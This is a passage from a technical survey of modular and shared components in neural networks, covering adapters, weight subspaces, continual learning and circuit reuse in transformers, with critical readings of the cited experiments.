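Neither of these systems gives an inspector a simple list of which tasks share what. Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, designed one that does, a multi-task learner whose modules are adapters. They call each adapter a latent skill, although in the terms used here an adapter is a component, and one skill may need several. The learner keeps an inventory of adapters and a task–skill matrix, a table with a row for each task and a column for each adapter. A 1 means that the task uses the adapter and a 0 means that it doesn't. The weights for a task are then

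base weights + average of the adapters with a 1 in the task's row

Suppose three adapters would change a weight by 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. A task with the row (1, 0, 1) uses the first and third adapters, so it changes the weight by their average, 0.3. A task with the row (1, 1, 0) changes it by 0.15. Averaging keeps the total change from growing with the number of adapters. The design resembles GO-MTL, with the adapters as the dictionary and a code of on–off switches. Each layer has its own adapters and matrix, so two tasks can share an adapter in one layer and not in the next.

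The learner has to find the adapters and the matrix together. Training works by small adjustments, which a switch with only two positions does not allow, so each cell of the matrix holds a probability *p* instead. At every training step the learner draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and sets the switch to

pu / (pu + (1 − p)(1 − u))

With *p* = 0.8, a draw of 0.1 sets the switch to about 0.31 and a draw of 0.9 sets it to about 0.97. Because the switch can now be partly on, the learner can calculate whether turning it up slightly would reduce the error, and it adjusts *p* accordingly. It adjusts the adapters in the same way. If training goes badly, every task ends up using every adapter and no adapter specialises. Ponti and colleagues counter this by adjusting the probabilities faster than the adapters, so that dividing the work well among the adapters reduces the error sooner than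 making every adapter general. A later version of the work, *Combining Parameter-efficient Modules for Task-level Generalisation* (2023), reports that adjusting both at the same speed made learning drastically slower in the first test.

That test used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which a system follows English instructions such as fetching an object or unlocking a door. BabyAI's designers built each level from a known list of abilities. Ponti and colleagues chose eight levels, gave the learner nine adapters, and counted the attempts it needed to succeed more than 99% of the time. The learner needed fewer attempts with the learned matrix than with one set of weights for all levels or separate weights for each level. It also did better with the learned matrix than with one the researchers had filled in from the designers' list. The researchers suggest that tasks can help each other in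 ways that experts don't foresee. This makes an inspector's job harder, because the division that worked best was not the one a person would recognise.

CrossFit, the second test, is a collection of 160 language tasks. The learner trained on 120 of them using BART Large, a language model whose roughly 400 million weights stayed frozen. Each adapter added less than 1% more weights. The learner then had to learn 20 new tasks from a few examples each, by finding a row for each task and adjusting the adapters. Its average score was 56.9, compared with 53.9 for a single adapter shared by all tasks and 49.4 for a separate adapter per task. When experts assigned one adapter each to question answering, text generation, classification and everything else, the average was 43.0.

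The learned matrix's gain over the single shared adapter was uneven. It did better on 13 of the 20 tasks, worse on five and tied on two. Two tasks, sorting news stories by topic and detecting one kind of hate speech, account for about three quarters of the total gain. On the news task, the shared adapter's score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The experiment supports a modest benefit from selective sharing, but not a general one.

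Nearly all the probabilities in the matrix settled close to 0 or 1, and tasks used the adapters about equally often. With four adapters there are 16 possible rows, and Ponti and colleagues used the rows to arrange the tasks in a hierarchy. Most of the tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell close together. The task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical used adapter 1. The sentiment task, a paraphrase task (MRPC) and a task on whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) used adapter 2. QQP and MNLI used both adapters.

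Ponti and colleagues present the matrix as an aid to interpretation, but its grouping is less sensible than it looks at first. It separates QQP from MRPC, though both test whether two sentences mean the same thing, and MNLI from RTE, though both test whether one sentence follows from another. It also gives sentiment the same row as paraphrase. The matrix accurately records which adapters each task uses, because the system uses it to select them, but it doesn't show what each adapter contributes.

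### Working out which computation is needed

All these learners are told which task they face, and look up or learn the code for it. *Separating the 'what' and 'how' of compositional computation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does not assume that learners are told the task. It studies recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and so can work through a task over time. The tasks come from neuroscience experiments and are built from a shared set of stages. For example, a task might involve watching a signal, remembering it during a delay and then responding.

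The design has two systems. The "what" system is a statistical model that infers, moment by moment, which stage the task has reached. It learns without labels, one trial at a time, and adds new stages as it encounters them. The "how" system is a recurrent network with low-rank components in its weights, similar in form to LoRA adapters. It combines these components according to the inferred stage. A new task made of familiar stages can therefore reuse existing components, and an unfamiliar stage can get a new one.

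The researchers report that the network learned tasks in sequence without catastrophic forgetting and performed competitively with other methods. It could also learn a task from a few examples by recombining components, and it showed potential for transfer from old tasks to new ones and the reverse. As with PICLE, the tasks had shared parts from the start. The results therefore show that a system can discover and use such parts when they exist, but not that everyday tasks divide up in the same way.

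### Does separate structure give separate function?

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested whether each module in a network does its own job, as people tend to assume when they see a diagram of one. The network had two sub-networks of 100 neurons each, and each sub-network received a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one sub-network's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other's if not. In the ideal division of labour, each sub-network recognises its own digit and sends the other only a single bit, which indicates whether that digit is odd or even.

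Béna and Goodman then varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction to all 10,000. They measured specialisation as

(own − other) / (own + other)

where "own" is how strongly a sub-network is linked to the digit it sees and "other" is how strongly it is linked to the other one. If a sub-network's activations allow 90% accuracy on its own digit and 30% on the other, the score is 0.5. A fully specialised sub-network scores 1, and one that handles both digits equally scores 0.

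They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained the final step of a sub-network to name each digit, after passing its output through a bottleneck of five neurons. Second, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were best at recognising one digit, and counted how many lay in each half. Third, they checked how similar a sub-network's activations stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. By the second, it rose earlier, but not substantially until the connections fell to about 11%. With 18% of the connections, the network's structure still looks clearly modular, but the halves could have almost no specialisation.

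In a follow-up study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) looked for conditions that do produce specialisation. It increased when neurons and connections were scarce. If both modules saw both digits, they divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Specialisation weakened when the two digits tended to match, since knowing one then helped to guess the other. Separate inputs and a shared output each encouraged specialisation.

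Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. With many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, the module meant for the other digit started to specialise in the visible one. A label such as "recognises the left digit" could therefore become wrong within a few steps.

These networks are tiny and learn one task, so we can't assume the 1% threshold holds for other systems. Training on many tasks that need different combinations may make modules specialise more strongly than training on a single task does. Still, the experiments show that a module's function can't be inferred from the wiring alone, even in a case designed to make this easy. Béna and Goodman also cite earlier work in which networks developed specialised modules but did not always combine them to solve new problems.

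### Module collapse

Modules can also fail to divide the work because most of them go unused. Many modular systems, including the mixture-of-experts layers in many large language models, use a router, a part of the network that selects which modules handle each input. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes how a router can come to choose one or two modules exclusively. Suppose one module is slightly better than the others at the start, or the router merely overestimates it. The router picks it more often, so it gets more training and improves, and the router then picks it even more often. The other modules never get the training that would make them useful.

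Collapse is a failure of training, not a sign that one module was enough. *Modular Networks* (2018) found that collapsed models fitted the data less well than models that kept their modules in use. To prevent collapse, it trained both the modules and the router for enough steps before reconsidering which modules should handle which examples. Earlier methods added a penalty that encouraged the router to use different modules for different examples in the same batch.

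*Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a review, lists several later remedies. One adds a term to the loss that rewards a close statistical link between the input and the chosen module, so that different inputs go to different modules. Another changes how the router calculates its scores, for instance by putting them on a common scale. A third sends every module a weighted mixture of the inputs, so none goes untrained. Some researchers merge modules by averaging their weights. As a simple safeguard, Mendez and Eaton's learner includes every module in the fixed arrangement for the first four tasks.

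Most of these remedies aim to make the system use its modules evenly, but even use can be misleading. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that several modules may encode the same concept while the router spreads its choices evenly among them, and that the usual checks for collapse would miss this. So the even use of adapters in Ponti and colleagues' matrix doesn't prove that the adapters differ. An inspector could test this directly by swapping one module for another. If the system's answers don't change, the two modules count as one component.

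## Do fine-tuned large models share weight directions?

The learners described so far share components because their designers made them do so. Ordinary fine-tuning (training an existing model further on data for one task) doesn't require this. But people have published thousands of fine-tuned models and adapters, so researchers can look for directions shared by those with the same architecture. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 1,200 models in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with the same architecture settle into nearly the same small subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their task and starting weights. Other researchers have found almost no overlap between the weight changes for different skills, but both findings can be right because they measure different things.

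### Stack, centre, decompose

The analysis handles one layer at a time. Suppose a layer's weights form a table of three rows and two columns. Model A has the columns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and model B has (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3). Stacking puts all four columns side by side. Centring subtracts their average, (1, 1, 1), which leaves (1, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 1), (2, 0, −2) and (−2, 0, 2). Decomposing finds the principal directions of these centred columns. Every one is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the average and this one direction rebuild the layer exactly in both models. The multipliers form each model's code, which is (1, −1) for model A and (2, −2) for model B.

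Real columns don't fit exactly, so the researchers keep the fewest directions that capture a chosen share of the variance. They can decompose the rows as well as the columns, in which case they subtract a separate average for each position in the table instead of one average column.

These directions describe columns and rows, not whole skills. In ELLA, a task that used three directions needed only three numbers. Here, with 16 directions for the columns and 16 for the rows, each model still needs its own 16 × 16 table of numbers for every weight matrix, so two models can share all 32 directions and still have very different tables.

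The largest test on adapters used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Each adapter was trained on a different task with written instructions. In every layer, most of the variance among the adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions. Adapters rebuilt from these shared directions still worked well, both on tasks in the collection and on new ones. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse, but that is a weak control because the leftover directions are by definition those along which the adapters vary least.

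Kaushik and colleagues also decomposed full sets of weights. They collected about 500 Vision Transformers, a kind of image network, from the public site Hugging Face, and left out the first and last layers, which vary with the image format and the number of classes. They rebuilt five other models from 16 of the shared directions. They ran similar tests on ResNet-50, an older image network. The table shows accuracy before and after rebuilding.

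| Networks | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformers, seen | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision Transformers, unseen | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50s, some trained from scratch | 90.89% | 87.58% |
| Nine ResNet-50s, all trained from scratch | 81.00% | 77.91% |

The average losses are small, but a single skill can lose much more. Among the five ResNet-50s, the accuracy of the network that identifies pet breeds fell from 93.48% to 83.81%, while the one that classifies satellite images lost almost nothing.

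A stricter test is whether a new skill can be learned inside a subspace already fixed by other skills. Kaushik and colleagues froze the shared directions and trained about 10,000 coefficients for each new image task, instead of the Vision Transformer's 86 million weights. Accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for full training, and 90.1% on a set of flower photographs, compared with 98.82%. The shared directions seem to lack something needed for the flower task.

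The paper also contains a theory, which its revised version describes "as conditional motivation, not as a proof of universality". The main theorem assumes that tasks come from one fixed source and that each model has learned its task accurately. Then the subspace estimated from T tasks approaches the best subspace of that size for the source, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. But any source of tasks has a best subspace of 16 directions, even if those directions capture only a tenth of the variance. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a small subspace is enough, which Kaushik and colleagues leave to the experiments.

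### What a common starting point can explain

Many of the models in these experiments may have started out alike. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so two models tuned from the same base have similar weights whatever they have learned. A common measure of this similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If each model's change is 5% as long as the base weights, and the two changes are at right angles to each other and to the base, the cosine between the full models is still 0.998.

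Centring doesn't always remove this resemblance. If models A and B are both untouched copies of a base whose columns are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the average column is again (1, 1, 1), and every centred column is again a multiple of (1, 0, −1). The analysis then finds a shared direction although neither model has learned anything. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of averaging departs from their theory, in which centring removes the shared base completely.

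Subtracting a separate average for every weight removes the base, but rebuilding adds it back. The reconstruction of an unseen Vision Transformer therefore starts from the average of 500 other models, then adds the unseen model's own code. If many of those 500 models come from the same base, their average may already classify images fairly well when combined with the unseen model's own final layer. The researchers report that the 500 models had varied starting weights, but they did not filter the collection, so it may include large families with a common ancestor. A score for the average model alone would show how much the 16 directions add.

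Adapters avoid part of this problem because they contain only the changes to the base, but the base can still influence which directions they use. Each training step changes a weight matrix by a sum of products, and each product multiplies a column of errors by a row of the layer's inputs. Since the frozen base produces most of the structure in those inputs, adapters for unrelated tasks may use similar row directions simply because they process English text through the same network. An appendix to the paper makes a similar connection, proving that two separately trained networks will have similar subspaces if, among other conditions, training selects the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most.

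Adapters can also look alike because they started from the same random values. Of the two thin matrices in a LoRA adapter, A acts on the layer's input and B produces the output. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If several adapters start with the same A and training changes it only a little, their A matrices will stay close to the same few directions whatever the tasks are. In *Lifelong Language-Conditioned Robotic Manipulation Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for six robot skills and found that the A matrices were much more alike than the B matrices. They concluded that A tends to learn shared knowledge and B tends to learn what is specific to each skill. A shared random start would produce the same pattern, so testing their conclusion requires starting each adapter from different random numbers.

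The nine ResNet-50s are the best evidence against these objections. Each started from its own random weights, and their training sets were largely separate, including faces, medical scans, street numbers and species of plants and animals. Shared directions among them are surprising because separately trained networks usually order their units differently. Kaushik and colleagues also report success with 20 small networks, each trained from scratch to represent a single 3D shape.

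But nine networks are very few for estimating a subspace. The researchers scored how well the collection suited the method at 0.0183, when they would normally want a layer to score at least 0.2. They consider the result more impressive because of the low score, since a better collection should give a better subspace. However, the result's significance depends on how many directions the subspace includes, because a subspace with enough directions can reconstruct any network. The ResNet-50s are good evidence that a common base isn't the whole explanation, but they don't establish that all networks of one architecture share a small subspace.

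### Learning continually in one subspace

If adapters do lie in a common subspace, a continual learner could store all its skills there. Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built a learner called Share on this idea in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*. They write in their introduction that the Universal Weight Subspace work "has proven" that weights often converge to shared subspaces, but the revised version of that work makes a weaker claim. Share requires only that the adapters for one base model have enough directions in common, so it doesn't depend on the hypothesis holding for all networks.

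Share keeps one dictionary for the B matrices and another for the A matrices, and works in three steps.

1. **Build the dictionaries.** Share stacks the matrices of one or more existing adapters, centres them and keeps the *k* strongest directions. If there are no adapters yet, it trains one on the first task.

2. **Learn a new task.** It copies a few of the strongest directions into a temporary set, then trains these copies along with new coefficients. The main dictionaries stay frozen.

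3. **Merge.** It rebuilds every old adapter from its code, adds the new adapter to the stack and finds the best *k* directions for the whole stack. It then calculates new codes for all the tasks by projecting their adapters onto these directions.

Merging needs no earlier data, but it discards whatever falls outside the new directions, so an old skill may get slightly worse with each merge. A variant called Share-full corrects this by retraining the codes on data from earlier tasks, which a strict continual learner is not allowed to use.

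Kaushik and colleagues used Share to train a model with 125 million weights on six tasks from the GLUE language tests, one after another. The average score was 78.69 with continual Share, 83.44 with Share-full, and 83.43 with a separate LoRA adapter for each task. The separate adapters took up 81.6 megabytes, 281 times as much as Share's 0.29.

The continual average includes one skill that Share probably never learned, the paraphrase task MRPC. Share scored 68.38 on MRPC just after training on it, and exactly the same after each later task. The standard MRPC validation set has 408 sentence pairs, of which 279 are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" scores 68.38%. Share's score is an average over three runs, so a match to two decimal places strongly suggests that the model gave the same answer every time. If so, the stable score is not evidence that Share remembered the skill.

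Separate adapters scored 86.76 on MRPC, and this task accounts for about two thirds of the gap between Share's average of 78.69 and the separate adapters' average of 83.43. Without MRPC, Share averages 80.7 and the separate adapters average 82.8. The other skills show very little forgetting. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the score was 56.00 after training and 55.99 at the end.

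Share-full scored 86.99 on MRPC, so its dictionaries could represent the skill. The failure seems to come from how Share learned MRPC as its second task, with directions from only one earlier task. Share-full's average supports the reconstruction claim for these six skills, but the continual result is weaker than the lack of forgetting suggests. Neither result shows that separately trained adapters use the same components for different skills, because Share's design requires its skills to share directions.

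### Does every task need an adapter?

Share compresses its adapters, but a learner might not need one for every task. Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026) with LiteLoRA, a continual learner that builds on SD-LoRA. SD-LoRA trains one adapter per task and adds them all to a frozen network.

For each task, LiteLoRA trains a new adapter and the classifier as usual. It then freezes both and makes one more pass through the data to train a single number, which acts as an on–off switch for the new adapter. The loss in this pass is the ordinary error plus a penalty for leaving the switch on. If the adapter reduces the error by less than the penalty, training tends to turn the switch off, and LiteLoRA then deletes the adapter.

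One test used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, divided into 20 tasks with ten classes each. LiteLoRA kept only 6 of the 20 adapters, and its accuracy averaged over the whole sequence was 65.75%, compared with 64.85% for SD-LoRA with all 20. With the tasks in two other orders, LiteLoRA kept 14 and 13 adapters. In both orders, its accuracy was still slightly higher than SD-LoRA's, but its forgetting was somewhat worse.

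The number of adapters therefore depends partly on which tasks the learner met first, so it is not a count of the separate skills in the 20 tasks. The choice of adapters, or chance, may also affect accuracy more than their number does. In further runs with the original order, accuracy was 62.20% with 3 adapters, 62.19% with 10 and 65.80% with 20, compared with 65.75% in the earlier run with 6.

An adapter may be deleted because the pretrained network already distinguishes the new classes and the task needs only a new classifier, so the deletion doesn't prove that an earlier adapter has replaced it. Pandey's experiments with BERT-base make this explanation plausible, since training only the final classifier came close to LoRA's result. LiteLoRA's network was also pretrained, on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled images.

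Running the frozen network with a new classifier and no adapters would test this explanation. Dieudonné and colleagues don't report that comparison, so we don't know whether it would do as well. The drop of about 3.6 points from 20 adapters to 3 suggests that adapters help on ImageNet-A, but it doesn't show how much the last three contribute.

Across 43 settings of the penalty on ImageNet-A, LiteLoRA never deleted the first task's adapter, but it deleted those of two later tasks in 88% of the settings. An early adapter may simply adjust the network to an unfamiliar kind of picture, after which many tasks need little more than a classifier. The tasks would then share one general adjustment, which is still useful, rather than several parts that different tasks combine. Dieudonné and colleagues warn that deleting adapters may fail when later tasks combine parts that earlier adapters don't fully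 capture.

### Skills at right angles

O-LoRA, a continual learner introduced in 2023, freezes each adapter after training and pushes the next one towards directions orthogonal to those of all earlier adapters, to stop new skills from disturbing old ones. *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) compared O-LoRA with other methods on T5-Large, an older language model. On one sequence of 15 classification tasks, O-LoRA scored 71.3 on average and lost 3.4 points to forgetting. A method that adds a new adapter for each task without the orthogonality constraint scored 62.8 and lost 12.8 points.

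O-LoRA shows that a model can learn many skills with little overlap between their adapters. It can't show that skills are naturally separate, because the training keeps the adapters apart. Orthogonal adapters can still interfere, since O-LoRA applies all of them to every input. On 15 more varied language tasks, it lost between 11 and 17 points to forgetting.

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap without imposing orthogonality. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about eight billion weights, first on mathematics, then on searching for information, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following precise instructions. After each stage, they measured the total weight change from the base model. The total changes after the customer service and instruction stages had a cosine of 0.98 with each other, while the change after mathematics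 had a cosine of about 0.08 with either.

Each total includes the changes from all earlier stages, so the totals for customer service and instruction following can be similar even if the two skills are not. Suppose three stages change the weights by (1, 0, 0), then (0, 10, 0), then (0, 0, 2). These changes are orthogonal, but the totals after each stage are (1, 0, 0), (1, 10, 0) and (1, 10, 2). The last two totals have a cosine of 0.98 because both contain the large middle change. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only what reinforcement learning had added at each stage, and found cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value.

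A cosine of 0.004 means that less than 0.002% of one increment's squared length lies along the other. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the skills use independent directions whatever the order of training. However, the increments come from a single sequence, in which each stage started from the previous stage's weights. If training on mathematics had already added something that search needed, training on search would not have had to add it again. This seems to have happened, since training on mathematics raised the score on a search test from 13.3 to 22.0 before any training on search. Skills learned in sequence can therefore share components even when the cosines between later increments are small.

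Small cosines don't mean that skills are independent in use, either. The search score was 45.2 after the search stage, fell to 14.6 after the customer-service stage, and recovered to 33.5 after the final stage, which trained on instructions. The isolated increments leave out the ordinary supervised training at the start of the customer-service stage, which may have caused part of the fall. The recovery is harder to explain if the skills are independent, because the final stage used only reinforcement learning and included no search training.

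### Why both findings can hold

Two weight changes can be orthogonal and still use exactly the same directions. Let u₁ and u₂ be two output directions at right angles to each other, and v₁ and v₂ two input directions at right angles, all with length one. The matrix u₁v₁ᵀ measures how much of v₁ is in the input and adds that much of u₁ to the output. Now compare two skills with the weight changes

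u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ  and  u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ

In the simplest case, one skill's weight change is a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other's has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The products of the matching entries add up to 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the changes are orthogonal, with a cosine of zero. But both depend on the same two input directions and produce the same two output directions. The skills differ only in how they combine these directions. Given the input (3, 2), one skill adds (3, 2) to the output and the other adds (3, −2).

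Pairing each of 16 input directions with each of 16 output directions gives 256 mutually orthogonal matrices. A layer could therefore hold 256 mutually orthogonal weight changes within a subspace as small as the one that Kaushik and colleagues found for the Mistral adapters. A cosine compares complete changes, while their analysis identifies the columns and rows that make up those changes. Skills can therefore share a subspace even when the cosines between their weight changes are small.

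This limits how much an inspector can learn from the subspace. If every adapter uses the same 16 directions, a list of them can't distinguish one skill from another, so the inspector needs the codes. The list also isn't unique, because even a single adapter can be written as infinitely many pairs of thin matrices, as *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

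Rahimi Azghan and colleagues' learner, also called Latent-LoRA, uses both properties. It freezes the strongest input and output directions of each pretrained weight matrix. For each task it trains only a small square matrix that connects the input directions to the output directions, so all the adapters lie in one subspace. A penalty also pushes the adapters' effects on the output towards right angles for every possible input, which is stricter than requiring a cosine of zero.

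On the sequence of 15 classification tasks where O-LoRA scored 71.3, Latent-LoRA scored 79.95 and lost 0.57 points to forgetting. Much of this advantage may come from its router, which estimates which task an input belongs to and uses that estimate to weight the adapters. But the scores show that one fixed subspace can hold 15 useful skills. Since the subspace's directions come from the pretrained weights alone, adapters may be able to share a subspace without having learned any new component in common.

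### Are complex skills built from simpler ones?

A shared subspace would be more informative if the change for a complex skill contained the changes for simpler ones. In *PRISM*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in π0.5, a large robot-control model. They trained an adapter for each of six skill families: picking and placing objects, opening doors, turning knobs, pressing buttons, turning levers, and moving the robot's base.

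The adapters had little in common when compared as whole weight changes. Cosines between the five object-handling skills ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, and cosines between these skills and moving the base were at most 0.043. In another set of adapters, which the researchers trained separately for 11 families, the cosines for the same pairs differed from these by only 0.016 on average, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

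Tao and colleagues also measured how many directions the skills needed, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of squared length along one principal direction. If six skills spread equally over six directions, the ratio is 6, and if they all lie along one direction, it is 1. The six adapters had a ratio of 5.59, and the set of 11 had a ratio of 10.78. Each family therefore needed almost a full direction of its own. A dictionary of complete weight changes, like the one in ELLA, would save almost nothing here.

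Tasks within the same family shared more. For three pick-and-place tasks, a single direction contained 94.8% of the squared length, and the ratio was only 1.11. Three tasks are very few, but the result suggests that the amount of sharing depends heavily on how varied the tasks are. This may also help explain why LiteLoRA could delete so many adapters. Its tasks all involved naming objects in similar photographs, whereas Wang and colleagues compared skills as different as mathematics and customer service.

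For the complex skills, Tao and colleagues trained one adapter on tasks that combine several families, such as washing lettuce, which involves turning a lever and moving an object. A weighted sum of the six skill adapters could rebuild 56% of this adapter's squared length, and the set of 11 could rebuild 56.7%. After the researchers randomly rotated the skill adapters, the figure was zero.

This is more direct evidence of shared parts than a common subspace is, because complete changes for simple skills reappear in the change for a complex one. But random directions are a weak control, since six of them cover almost none of such a large weight space. An adapter for an unrelated task on the same robot would be a stronger control, because it would show how much of the 56% comes from general adjustment to the robot and its surroundings. No weighted sum of the simple skills' changes can produce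 the remaining 44%, which Tao and colleagues suggest may handle the transitions between skills.

They used these findings to design PRISM, a system that freezes an adapter for each family, adds a small trainable part to each adapter, and uses a router to mix them as the robot works. In the main experiment, which had three families, PRISM succeeded in 56.43% of attempts at simple tasks and 20.00% at complex ones. A single shared adapter succeeded in 49.82% and 10.25% when it also trained on stored examples of the simple tasks, and in 17.86% and 17.50% when it did not.

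On complex tasks, PRISM succeeded in 80 of 400 attempts and the adapter without stored examples in 70, a difference that could easily be chance. PRISM's advantage on simple tasks is much larger, but it was given the skill to use for each of them. Training on the complex tasks also changed PRISM's vision network and other shared parts, so its success on them may not come from the frozen skills. A direct test would be to switch off one skill's adapter during a complex task and check whether only the matching part of the task fails.

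## Do ordinary networks reuse parts across skills, and can one skill be removed?

Researchers have also switched off or altered parts of networks without separate adapters or modules to see which skills change. The results depend heavily on the size of the part. Whole blocks of a language model serve almost every task, while small groups of neurons can be much more specialised.

### How researchers find a circuit

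Most of these tests use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and MLP blocks, which are small ordinary networks, process each token's list separately. A circuit is the set of heads, blocks or neurons that together produce a particular behaviour.

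The prompt "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a ring to" should continue with "Anna". If the second sentence starts with Anna instead, the answer is "Ben". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores every activation, then runs the first prompt again with one head's output replaced by its stored output from the second. Suppose the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Ben" is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. If the replacement lowers the difference on the first prompt from 4 to 1, the head accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the prompts.

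This procedure, activation patching, can't show whether the head changed the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching holds the later heads at their original values, except those whose response the researcher wants to measure. The researcher starts with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looks for the heads that affect those, and works back towards the input.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

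Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching to study two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small, older language model. The first task is to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and mover heads copy the remaining name into the answer. The second task lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Some heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier, content gatherer heads pass on which object it is, and mover heads copy a colour.

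When Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, the name circuit used the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the score of any word it attends to, and the colour circuit used the three content gatherers. Two sets of this size drawn at random from the model's 384 heads would share about two. The researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap, and a different cut-off would change the figure.

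GPT2-Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence of reuse than the effect on the mover heads, because the researchers' change to the inhibition heads already specified which colours were wrong. After that change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the name circuit. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore works for both names and colours. But the unaltered model doesn't use that connection well for colours, so the experiment shows only that the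 heads can be reused. The evidence that the model already reuses parts comes from the 25 shared heads.

### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A large overlap means less if unrelated tasks overlap too. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with five models of two to four billion weights and six tasks, including addition, logic, completing names and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit was the parts that made this top 10% in at least half the examples. They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons.

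| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For circuits made of heads or blocks, removing a different task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples that a list of them would describe only a small part of what the model does on any one example. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

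In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so its importance to two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks share a method. Li and Subramani apply this criticism to earlier studies of reuse, including Merullo and colleagues', but it only partly applies to that study because its 78% figure counts only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also mention that, in a smaller GPT2 model, a circuit for comparing numbers shares almost no heads with the name circuit. A stronger control would be to remove the 25 shared heads and check whether the model can still do an unrelated task.

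The choice of scoring method also affects which parts appear to be shared. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. An inspector could therefore mistake an artifact of the scoring method for a shared part of the model.

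### Does overlap predict success?

Circuit overlap would be more useful if it predicted what a model can do. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They compared each sum with a version that had its plus and minus signs swapped, and gave every neuron in the MLP blocks a score:

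(activation on the original − activation on the swapped version) × (effect of a small increase in the activation)

The effect is the change in how strongly the model favours its answer to the original over its answer to the swapped version. If a neuron's activation is 5 for "44 + 22" and 2 for "44 − 22", and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference, its score is 0.3. The score estimates the effect of patching a neuron without a separate run for each one. A format's circuit was the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores.

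| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 between two circuits of equal size means about a quarter of each circuit's neurons are also in the other. Chance would give about 1%. The models therefore reuse some neurons, but most of the English circuit's neurons are not in the other circuit.

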